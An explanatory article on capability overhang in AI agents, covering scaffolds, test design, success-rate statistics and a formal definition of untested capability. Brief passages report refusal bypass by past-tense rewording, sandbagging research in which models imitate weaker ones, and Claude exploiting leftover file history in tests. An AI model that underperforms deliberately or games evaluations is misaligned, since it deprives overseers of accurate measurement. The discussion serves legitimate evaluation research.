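# Capability overhang in deployed AI agents: untested capabilities and how they differ from software bugs

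## AI agents and how they are tested before release

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can act through tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. Without such a program, a language model only turns text into more text. Developers have built agents for research, software engineering, customer service and robot control, among other work, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

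Companies test their AI agents before release, but users then make other requests, connect other tools, and sometimes get an agent to do work that no tester tried. An agent's untested capabilities are called its capability overhang. How this overhang can exist depends on what an agent consists of and what tests of it measure.

### One task through the loop

In a fictitious example, a company gives its staff an AI agent that can read email, open spreadsheets, run code and send messages. The agent's job is to answer questions about expenses, and the company tested it on 300 such questions before release.

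An employee asks an AI agent whether the company has paid them back in full for their hotel in Lyon. The question goes first to the program around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or the harness. The scaffold combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's question into one long text, and runs the model on it. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool, in this case the mailbox search, and supplies the words to search for. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the scaffold picks out the call, runs the search and adds the result, a hotel invoice for €412, to the end of the long text.

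Then the scaffold runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model outputs a call to open the reimbursements spreadsheet, and the scaffold adds the matching rows to the text. On the third pass the model writes a few lines of code that add up two part payments, and the scaffold runs them. On the fourth pass the output contains no tool call, only a sentence saying that the company has paid €380 and that €32 is outstanding. The scaffold treats the missing call as the end of the task and shows the sentence to the employee.

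The model chooses each step, and the scaffold carries it out. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the scaffold merges separate streams of information into a single input for the model, attaches details such as date and source, and converts the model's text output into real commands. In the expenses agent, only the standing instructions are specific to expenses. The four tools would suit most other office work just as well.

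Scaffolds differ in how they organise the loop. In the plain version, called ReAct, the model alternates between planning and acting. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two other scaffolds. In one, the model writes a whole plan before it has any tools, then starts afresh with that plan. In the other, the same model serves as a planner that splits up the task, an actor that does the pieces, and a rater that decides whether the work is finished or needs another attempt.

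### What is fixed at release and what is not

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The developer sets them through training, first by exposing the model to enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, and then by refining the result, for instance by rewarding good outputs. Ordinary use after release does not change the weights. An email that the expenses agent reads on Monday can affect its work on Tuesday only if the scaffold has stored the email and puts it into the text again.

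A model's weights can change after release. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep updating the systems they have released, often by further training. The same product name can therefore refer to different weights in spring and in autumn. Some developers also publish their weights for download, and anyone with the skill and the computers can train those models further. But within one version of a model, the weights are the same for every user, and runs differ because of what surrounds the model, how much work it is allowed to do, and chance.

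A model's setup in a given run consists of the scaffold, the prompt, the tools and the permissions. The prompt is the text of the instructions and the request, and the permissions are the rules on what the tools may access. The budget is the computing, time, money and number of attempts allowed for a task. Testers often state it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and produces, or in turns of the loop. In one set of tests of hacking skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set a limit of 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns. Both limits were far above what testers usually allow.

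| Part | In the expenses agent | Who can change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model that the company rents from a developer | The developer, with a new version |
| Scaffold | The program that runs the loop | The company |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, plus the employee's question | The company and the employee |
| Tools | Email, spreadsheets, code, messages | The company |
| Permissions | Which mailboxes the agent may read, to whom it may write | The company |
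| Budget | A limit on tokens and time for each question | The company; an employee can add attempts by asking again |

Many businesses build their agents on a model that another company trained, so the model and the agent are released separately and usually tested separately. The model's developer tests it in scaffolds it chooses, without knowing which tools its customers will attach. The company that makes the expenses agent then tests the finished agent only on expenses tasks.

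### How a test works

Written guidance on such tests is mostly recent and describes similar steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, has three stages: decide on the objective and choose the tasks, run the test, then analyse and report the results. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had already described a similar procedure for agents. Its testers first look for a good setup on practice tasks. They then run the agent on separate test tasks with a fixed token budget and number of runs, score each run and combine the scores.

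The choice of tasks depends on what the tester wants to know. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide to automated tests of language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union. Many of the guide's practices also apply to agents. It advises testers first to decide why they are testing, then to define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge what the definition leaves out, because the definition limits the claims that the result can support. The expenses company wants to know whether its agent answers staff questions correctly, so it collects the kinds of questions that staff ask. This is sensible and close to the advice in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which recommends starting with the checks that the team already makes by hand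 and the tasks that users commonly try. It describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

Next, the tester decides on the setup and the budget. For a product, Anthropic advises testing an agent that works in roughly the same way as the one customers will get. Measuring how well a model can do a task also requires elicitation, which means trying to find the setup in which the model performs the task best. Common techniques, according to AISI, include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, adding a scaffold, and generating several candidate answers and keeping the best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term slightly more broadly, to mean bringing a model's performance to whatever level suits the purpose of the test.

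If a tester adjusts the prompt during elicitation until the agent does well on certain questions, the agent's score on those questions will overstate its ability, because the prompt has been fitted to them. The network's guide therefore recommends using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score, with a handful more for first experiments. A company that wants 300 expenses questions in its final set would need another 700 to 1,200 for tuning. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be smaller when there are many questions.

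A model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers learn little from a single attempt at each task. Starace gave each agent three attempts per question. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports ten attempts for every pairing of task and model, for a total of 6,390 runs across nine models. Each attempt has to start from a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage from the recorded file history of earlier attempts.

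Scoring an agent is harder than scoring a quiz. The grader can be code, another language model or a person, and it can check either the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Graders also make mistakes. In one test, the grader marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991... According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is most often broken. This is one reason to write a reference solution for each task and check that the grader accepts it.

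### The success rate

The usual result is a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the expenses agent makes one attempt at each of the 300 questions and gets 270 right. Its success rate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in which expenses questions the company picked, but not for how the agent would do on other kinds of questions. Making three attempts at each question would not triple the evidence, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Starace therefore treated all the attempts at a question as one block when he estimated his margins.

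An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on one task and five times in ten on another averages 70%, which describes neither. The usefulness of a success rate also depends on how many attempts the user gets. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all $k$ succeed, called pass^k, is $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k about 42%. Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a right answer and discard the others, such as a programmer with a good set of checks. Consistency, which pass^k measures, matters more for an employee who asks about a hotel bill and believes the reply.

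All these figures concern an agent's capability, meaning what it can do. Its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, needs different tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that can teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

### Why the score belongs to the model and its setup together

Evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together", according to Anthropic. Reports often say only that a model "scores 90%" on a test, which for an agent is shorthand that leaves out the harness.

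The expenses agent's score changes with its tools, permissions and turn limit, even when the model's weights stay the same. Without the tool that runs code, the model has to add up forty receipts in its own text, where it is more likely to make a mistake. If the company withdraws permission to read the reimbursements spreadsheet, the agent can't answer any question about past payments. A limit of two turns would have cut off the question about the hotel in Lyon before any answer appeared.

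Starace's experiment isolates part of this effect. He tested five models in each of the three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a collection of tasks for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model had three attempts per question in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. A single model's measured accuracy differed by as much as 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. The study was designed to hold the rest of the setup constant, but the ReAct scaffold kept its own web browser while the other two used a search tool, so comparisons with ReAct reflect differences in both the loop and the tools.

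The token budget also affects an agent's test results. AISI ran agents at a range of token budgets and concluded that a model's capability is better described by a curve than by a single score. A test with one fixed budget measures one point on that curve. Results also differ depending on whether the same number of tokens goes into one long run or several shorter ones.

For this reason, OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations says that it wants comparisons between systems to include the task set, tools, scoring method, harness and budget. OpenAI concedes that building a harness for each combination of task and system, the ideal way to get the most out of each system, is impractical at present. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would add the exact model version and the company that runs it, because two providers can serve the same model with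 materially different capabilities. A complete result for the expenses agent would therefore give the 90% along with the model version and its provider, the scaffold, the wording of the standing instructions, the four tools and their permissions, the token and time limits, and a note that the agent attempted each of the 300 questions once.

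## What "capability overhang" means

Some writers on AI use "capability overhang" to mean abilities of a system that nobody has discovered yet, while others use it to mean known abilities that people don't use. The expenses agent could have either kind of overhang. Its owner would respond to the first with more tests and to the second with staff training.

### History of the term

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and formerly of OpenAI, used the term in March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4. In his newsletter, Import AI, he noted that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models on hard tests, accepted images, and could take in far longer texts. He inferred from this that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. He wrote that, at release, neither OpenAI nor the companies already building on GPT-4 had "a clue as to the true extent" of what it could do. He expected people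 to find out together over the following years, and thought that until then nobody would know the full range of possible misuses either. Clark gave no example of a hidden ability, so his claim was a prediction rather than a finding.

By January 2026 OpenAI was using the term differently. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), an OpenAI report aimed at governments, defines the overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a short OpenAI statement from the same month, extends the definition to the value that most people, businesses and countries get from AI. OpenAI keeps a little of Clark's meaning in the statement, where it notes that finding new uses for the tools takes a community of people exploring them. But most of what OpenAI counts as overhang is ability that it knows about and would like people to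 use more.

OpenAI estimated this gap from ChatGPT usage data by counting reasoning tokens, which a model produces while it works on a problem before answering. Harder questions usually lead to more of them. OpenAI looked only at Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models and tools. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Per message, the ratio was almost 3, which suggests that heavy users also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the typical Plus user, and usage per person was 3 times as high in leading countries as in lagging ones.

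In a footnote, OpenAI calls the comparison between typical and heavy users an "imperfect proxy" because it does not measure the limit of what the tools can do. OpenAI also thinks the figures are too low, since they leave out the more expensive Pro plan and capabilities available only to developers.

A more basic problem is that the factor of 7 measures how unevenly people use ChatGPT, by comparing some users with others. An ability that nobody has found adds no tokens to either group, so even a very large overhang in Clark's sense would not change the ratio. A low count doesn't show that someone is missing anything, since a person who wants recipe ideas needs little reasoning. OpenAI also sells the product it wants people to use more, and the report goes on to promote the company's programmes for governments.

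Users can also overestimate what AI models can do. According to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, complained in February 2026 that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or too big, such as billion-dollar problems.

Ethan Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, defines the term much as OpenAI does, as the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them, but his best example is closer to Clark's meaning. He gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer, without saying how to make one. The model used Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, to build an animated scene, added voices and music, and delivered the film after 45 minutes. Mollick had not known that it could use Blender. The anecdote doesn't show whether OpenAI knew.

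Three days later, Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, described several overhangs that have formed because models improve so quickly. He argued that a slower pace would reduce them, which would benefit the leading AI companies. He begins his discussion of the capability overhang with harnesses. He had earlier attributed the appeal of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to changes in its harness. He has since built his own harness, which he found difficult but possible. If customers can build their own, the developer's harness no longer limits what they can get out of a model.

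The older terms "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" refer to computing power rather than abilities. People disagree so much about the details that the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends avoiding the terms or defining them at every use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), for instance, applies the idea to the chips, factories and digital text that existed before ChatGPT and that AI companies could quickly put to use.

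### A definition

Clark's sense is the useful one for judging whether tests have covered what an agent can do. It is hard to apply directly because it depends on what everyone knows, which can't be checked. It is easier to compare the results testers got before release with those users could get.

Take a task $t$ and a setup $s$, and fix a budget that has to cover both building the setup and running the agent. Let $p(t,s)$ be the chance that the agent completes the task in that setup within the budget. Let $U$ be the setups that users can build within the budget, and $V_t$ the setups in which testers tried task $t$ before release. The agent's reachable capability on the task is the highest chance of success over the setups in $U$, and its tested capability is the highest over those in $V_t$. The capability overhang is the difference:

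$$O(t) = \max_{s \in U} p(t,s) - \max_{s \in V_t} p(t,s)$$

Both terms refer to the same model weights. Both are defined by the best setup rather than the average one, because a user who finds a good prompt or tool can keep using it and tell others.

If testers never tried the task, $V_t$ is empty and the tested capability is unknown, not zero. Since there is nothing to subtract, the whole reachable capability counts as overhang. The difference can also be negative if testers had something that users can't get, such as an internal tool. In that case the agent has no overhang on the task.

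The set $U$ depends on who the users are. A company that rents a model can write any scaffold and attach any tool, while the employees who use its expenses agent can only reword their requests. So the same weights may have a large overhang relative to the developer's tests and a small one relative to the company's. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) supports this focus on users for misuse, where the only abilities that matter are those humans can draw out of a system. It makes an exception for AI systems that act autonomously, because missed abilities are more worrying there. For example, an agent that rewrote its own scaffold might reach a setup that none of its users would have thought of.

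Discovering a capability after release reveals an overhang but doesn't reduce it, because the definition counts only tests made before release. In Clark's usage, by contrast, the overhang shrinks as people learn what a model can do. Testers can add the discovery to their tests for the next version of the agent.

The definition applies to one task at a time. A single figure for a whole agent would require a list of all tasks and a weight for each, and nobody has such a list. A claim that a model has a large overhang can mean at most that $O(t)$ is large for many tasks, or for a few very important ones.

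Nobody can fully measure the overhang, even for one task, because nobody can try every setup in $U$. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found a model's best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is common knowledge that tests set only a lower bound on capability, and adds that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort spent trying to get the model to do it. Finding one better setup proves that an overhang exists and gives its minimum size. A long search by skilled people that finds no better setup makes a large overhang less likely, but can't show that the overhang is zero.

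A reader could object that capability belongs to the agent alone, not to the agent and its setup together. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) favours a similar view, that testers should work out a system's inherent properties from the demands that different tasks make on it. Suppose the expenses agent adds up 10 receipts almost perfectly, makes occasional mistakes with 20 and makes many with 40. A tester could then predict fairly well how it would do with 30, so calling its ability on that task "unknown" seems pedantic.

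This is a good objection when the untested task lies between tested ones. It is weaker for a new kind of task, because the prediction depends on knowing which abilities the task needs and how difficulty affects performance, which the paper concedes is a demanding requirement. The prediction also depends on the agent's setup. For example, an agent with a tool that runs code can handle 40 receipts about as easily as 10.

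### Untested tasks and weak setups

Some of an agent's overhang comes from tasks that nobody tested. Suppose an employee in purchasing asks the expenses agent to compare a year of supplier invoices with the contracts and list every overcharge. None of the company's 300 test questions resembles this. A one-line request succeeds 65% of the time. The best request an employee could write names the folders and takes one supplier at a time, and it succeeds 80% of the time. The reachable capability is 80%, the tested capability is unknown, and the overhang is the full 80 percentage points. The company would be wrong to record the agent's ability on this task as zero, or to assume it is 90% because the agent scored 90% on expenses.

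The rest comes from tasks that testers tried in a weaker setup than users can build. Some of the 300 questions do ask whether a claim fits the travel policy. The testers wrote each of these as a single line, which gives the agent a 60% chance of answering correctly. An employee can raise that to 90% by telling the agent to find the policy, list the conditions and check the claim against each one. This 30-point difference is the part of the overhang called the elicitation gap.

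Testing a previously untested task can reduce its overhang to an elicitation gap. If the company had tried the invoice task with the one-line request and accurately measured the 65% result, the overhang would have fallen from 80 points to 15, all of it elicitation gap. In this example, a crude test reveals much more than refining the prompt afterward might.

Whether a capability counts as untested also depends on how broadly the tester describes the task. If testers sampled questions about company documents but happened to include none that compare invoices with contracts, that comparison is untested as a task of its own, but tested as part of "answer questions from company documents". The narrower description is safer, because an agent can do much better or worse on some cases than its success rate on the broad task suggests.

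"Elicitation gap" is an established term. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses it for the difference that elicitation makes to a model's results, and adds the term "publication elicitation gap" for how academic papers reflect that difference. Wording on internet forums is looser. One commenter on the post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* accepts that there may be an "elicitation overhang" but doubts that it has grown recently. This doubt is compatible with the definition, which does not imply that the gap is large or growing.

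### Neighbouring ideas

The table applies these distinctions to five tasks for the expenses agent. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Best test score | Reachable capability | Use by staff | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the company has repaid a hotel bill | 90% | 90% | Daily | No gap |
| Add up a team's travel costs for the year | 90% | 90% | Almost never | Adoption gap |
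| Check a claim against the travel policy | 60% | 90% | Daily | Overhang of 30 points |
| Compare invoices with contracts | None | 80% | Never | Overhang of 80 points |
| Convert receipts in foreign currencies | 95% | 70% | Weekly | Test overstates ability |

The second row is the case OpenAI and Chatterji describe. The company tested the yearly total and the agent does it well, but hardly anybody asks for it. More testing would not help, but telling team leaders about it might. The invoice comparison is also unused, but nobody can recommend it to staff until someone confirms that it works. If the company tests it for the next version and staff still ignore it, the ability moves from the overhang to the adoption gap.

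Abilities that appear as models grow are not necessarily overhangs. Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) begins with the observation that language models predictably become more capable as developers invest more in them, even without targeted innovation. It reproduces a graph from OpenAI in which one measure of performance follows a steady trend as training computation rises ten-billion-fold, up to GPT-4. The graph compares models with different weights, whereas an overhang concerns a single set of weights. If a small model fails at the invoice comparison in every setup and a larger one succeeds, the ability has appeared with size. The larger model has an overhang only if its testers missed that ability.

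Propensity is harder to separate from capability, because an agent that declines a task also fails it. The expenses agent can write to every employee at once. A tester measures that capability by asking the agent to do so in various ways and recording the best success rate. The tester measures the propensity by giving the agent ordinary expenses questions and counting how often it writes to everyone unasked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt it.

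A propensity can still cause an overhang. If an agent tends to refuse a request as testers worded it, but users find a wording it accepts, the testers' score was too low and the difference is part of the elicitation gap. The same would happen if an agent performed below its ability in tests. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that further training can make a model imitate the capability profile of a weaker one. This shows that such underperformance is possible, but not that released agents do it.

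In the last row of the table, the test score is higher than anything users can achieve. The formula uses the true chances of success, but testers have only estimates, which can be too high. The training data may have included the test questions, or a grader may accept wrong answers. Chance alone can also inflate the score when testers try many setups and report the best. If 20 setups each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested ten times, there is about a 67% chance that at least one will succeed eight or more times. Reporting that setup's score as the tested capability would make the overhang look smaller than it is, or even negative. Real test scores can be too low as well as too high, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

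### Four hard cases

**The prompt contains the solution.** An employee works out that the company owes €32, writes this in the prompt and asks the agent for the amount. The agent answers correctly every time. If these answers counted toward reachable capability, it would be close to 100% on any task whose answer fits into a prompt, and the term would be useless.

The definition excludes this case because building a setup counts toward the budget, and an employee who doesn't have the answer cannot write that prompt without first doing the task. Hints are less clear. Mollick reports that models designing web pages tend to put little headlines above the headlines, and that a user needs some grounding in design to know to ask them to stop. That request takes a designer little effort and leaves nearly all of the work to the model, so it belongs in $U$ if designers are among the users. If the prompt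 specified the position of every element, the designer would be doing the design work instead of the model.

Someone who studies misuse could reasonably find this definition too strict. If an expert and an agent together produce something dangerous that neither could produce alone, it hardly matters who contributed which part. The definition can cover such cases if the tester names experts as the users and includes their working time in the budget, but it then describes the pair's capability and gives little information about the agent alone.

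**Success comes once in 10,000 attempts.** A tester who makes ten attempts will almost certainly see ten failures. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 63%, and with 30,000 it is about 95%. Whether the capability is reachable depends on the cost of the attempts and on how hard it is to recognise a successful one. At €0.10 per attempt, 10,000 attempts cost €1,000. If a program can check each answer, that may be the total cost. If a person needs a minute to check each one, the checking takes 167 hours, which is too long if the budget is one working day.

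Many people would deny that an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can do the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The agent doesn't meet that standard alone, but it does when combined with a checking program and given enough attempts, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the system.

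The sceptics have a better argument when the target is a four-digit code. A program that guesses at random also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, and no one would call it skilled at finding codes. The definition still counts the code as reachable, because the user ends up with it. It would help to report how well random guessing does on the same budget, so that readers can see how much the model adds.

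**The setup costs more than hiring a person.** Suppose it costs €20,000 to build a scaffold that lets the agent resolve one disputed bill, and an accountant would do it for €500. The capability is within reach on a budget of €20,000 but not on €500. Whether it counts as overhang therefore depends on the budget, so a claim about overhang has to state the budget.

For a single ordinary bill, the accountant's fee seems like the right limit, since nobody would sensibly pay more. But a scaffold can be reused, and over 1,000 similar bills the cost of building it falls to €20 per bill. The fee is also a poor limit for work that people refuse to do. An attacker who can't hire a willing expert may pay far more for an agent than an honest expert would charge, so a security tester should base the budget on what the attacker could spend.

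**Further training is needed.** A model cannot do some tasks in any setup until someone trains it on examples. Training changes the weights, while a setup includes only what surrounds them, so the definition treats the trained model as a new version with its own tested and reachable capability. Without this rule, the term would also cover abilities the model never had, because enough training can add them.

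This is the most disputable of the four rulings. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* lists further training alongside scaffolding among the changes that could make a model succeed where it had failed. When anyone can download a model's weights, counting a new scaffold but excluding an afternoon of training that costs the same is artificial. The forum commenter who wrote of an "elicitation overhang" similarly worried that models might give much more help with biological weapons after a decent amount of elicitation effort, which would make those with published weights more dangerous than they seem.

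There is also no clean test for whether a short course of training taught a model something new or only brought out what it had already learned. It would help if testers of downloadable models reported two figures, one for the weights as released and one for the weights after any further training users could do within the same budget.

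## Why tests of intended uses miss capabilities

The company behind the expenses agent tested it on expenses questions because it wanted an agent for expenses. Such tests can miss capabilities even when testers are careful. The argument for this has four premises: training gives a model abilities that nobody listed; testers choose tasks based on the uses they intend; users bring other tasks and setups; and a failed test shows only that the agent failed in the testers' setup. If all four are true, users will be able to get an agent to do some things that no test result shows. The argument doesn't settle how many such things there are or how much they matter, and each premise faces a serious objection.

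### Training produces abilities that nobody listed

In its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and it tends to pick up whatever abilities help with that, without developers having to specify them. For example, being able to add helps it predict the last line of an invoice, and knowing how contracts work helps it predict the end of a clause. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word captures only part of what developers want from a model, and they give this as one reason developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities. Inspecting the trained weights doesn't yet help much, because researchers often can't trace how a given input leads to a given output.

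But developers choose much of what a model learns. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. A developer that trains a model on thousands of programming exercises should expect it to program well.

A developer knows which tasks it trained a model on, but not how far the learning carries over to other tasks. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have got round the refusals by rewriting the requests in the past tense. If developers can't foresee where a behaviour they deliberately trained will stop working, they probably can't foresee the limits of abilities they never aimed for.

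The premise covers only capabilities the weights already support. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or another form of steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Users who can't change the weights will find only latent capabilities.

### Testers choose tasks from the uses they intend

Good test tasks take a long time to make. If it takes an hour to write an expenses question, work out the answer and check the grader, 300 questions take one person about seven and a half weeks. The company has no reason to spend another seven weeks on questions about supplier contracts if it doesn't plan to offer that service.

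Developers of the underlying models test much more widely than this. They run general benchmarks and look hard for uses they want to prevent, such as cyberattacks. Many also employ red teams, people who search a system for weaknesses and can change their approach as they learn about it.

The wider tests still depend on what testers think to look for. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's findings vary with its members, its instructions and the tools it gives the model, and that finding no risks does not show that risks are low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that a team could overlook, in which a language model also trained on genomic data identifies biological threats that people have missed.

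Many capabilities also fall outside both the product team's tests and the red team's. Neither team has a reason to test whether the agent can compare a year of supplier invoices with the contracts, because that is neither an expenses question nor a danger to the public. Harmless overhang like this may well be the most common kind, because nobody is responsible for looking for it.

### Users bring other tasks and other setups

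*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a typical test set contains hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed language models process billions a day. If only one request in a million were of a kind that no tester had tried, a billion requests would include a thousand such requests.

Users also change the setup. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical advice systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. Nobody could predict this difference by testing the model alone, because both systems use the same weights. The paper is about alignment,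 roughly whether a system behaves as people want, but the same reasoning applies to what a system can do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who write about propensities, point out that many tests assume results carry over from one scaffold to another and from one situation to another. They find the assumption about scaffolds unsubstantiated, but concede that the evidence against it is still preliminary.

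A tester could try to avoid these problems by testing on real requests. The expenses company could collect last year's emails to its accounts department, or let 50 employees use the agent for a month before release. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) have this kind of testing in mind in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It is much better than inventing questions, and may be good enough for routine work.

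A test built from last year's emails can miss capabilities because people mostly ask for what they expect to get. No one asked the accounts department to check every invoice against every contract, because everyone knew it would take weeks. Once employees learn that the agent can do it in an afternoon, their requests will change, and the old emails will no longer represent them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own work, which assumes that requests in testing and in use come from the same population. They expect that users may use models in new settings as the models' capabilities allow.

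### A success proves more than a failure

An agent's reachable capability depends only on the best setup that users can build. If the agent succeeds repeatedly in one such setup, its chance of success there must be fairly high, and its reachable capability must be at least as high. Failures in other setups can't lower it, because even a thousand failures in one setup only limit how high the agent's chance of success could be in that setup.

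Suppose the expenses agent fails ten times to read a scanned receipt from Budapest. The scaffold may have dropped the image before it reached the model. If so, an employee who pastes in the receipt's text will get the right answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise warns against treating a single failed item as a lack of capability, because the cause could be ambiguous wording, an unlucky output or a mistake in extracting the answer. It infers a weakness only from consistent failure on similar items, and describes the weakness narrowly. A model that can find a fact in one passage but can't combine evidence from several paragraphs has a narrower weakness than poor reading comprehension.

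A success on a test may not prove an ability. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that inferring an ability from a score requires a theory of what capability is, and that testers often leave theirs unstated. Models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut that would be useless elsewhere, which inflates their scores. They can also succeed by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore requires a minimum chance of success before it counts a task as within a model's capability, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* requires the model to still succeed after small changes in wording.

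A single success shows that an outcome is possible, but showing that the agent can produce it reliably takes more work. A tester can repeat the task, reword it and remove the answer options within a day or so. Repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation, since an agent that guesses on questions with four options has less than one chance in a million of getting ten in a row right. Ruling out an ability, by contrast, would mean trying every setup users could build.

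The other objection is that if skilled people try for months to get an agent to do something and never succeed, their failure is evidence that it can't. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report none, burglary is probably rare or absent, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. Testers can also give themselves advantages that users lack, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that such testers could in principle rule out some misuse, provided that attackers can't obtain the same advantages, but doubts that current tests are good enough.

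This is right, so failure is some evidence. But nobody knows how many setups users could build for an agent, or which ones are likely to work, so testers can't calculate what share they have tried, as they could calculate what share of a city's known number of residents has replied.

### What 300 failures rule out

Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no cases doesn't mean the risk is zero. Seeing no cases does limit how large the risk can plausibly be, and the same calculation gives a plausible upper limit on an agent's success rate at a task when it has had no successes in testing.

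Suppose the expenses company wonders whether its agent can divide a shared restaurant bill among the right departments. Testers try 300 different bills, once each, and the agent fails every time. If its true chance of success is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If the chance of success on each attempt were above about 1%, more than 95% of 300-attempt tests would produce at least one success. A test with no successes therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on that chance, and the true figure may be zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the same bound (3/300, or 1%).

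The test result is compatible with a success rate of up to one per cent. If the company sells the agent to other firms, whose employees try to divide 100,000 bills a day, that could mean up to 1,000 successes a day.

The bound holds only if users' bills resemble the test bills. Li and colleagues show that testers don't have to sample tasks exactly as users will, but they must know how the two mixtures differ so that they can give more weight to tasks they sampled too rarely. This correction fails for any kind of task that users bring but testers never sampled, because there is no result to weight. If such tasks make up 5% of users' bills, the agent could succeed on all of them, which would raise the upper bound for the whole mixture to about 6%, or nearly 6,000 successes a day.

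The 1% is also an average over requests, while reachable capability depends on the best request. If one wording in 200 makes the agent divide bills correctly every time and the others never work, the average success rate is 0.5%. Testers who picked a wording at random for each bill would have had a 22% chance of never picking the one that works. An employee who finds that wording can use it for every bill, so the overhang is close to 100 percentage points even though the average is below the testers' 1% bound.

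Very small chances of success also matter if people keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a test of 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of recording no successes. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. It fits 1,000 employees making different requests better than one employee repeating the same hopeless request, who may fail every time.

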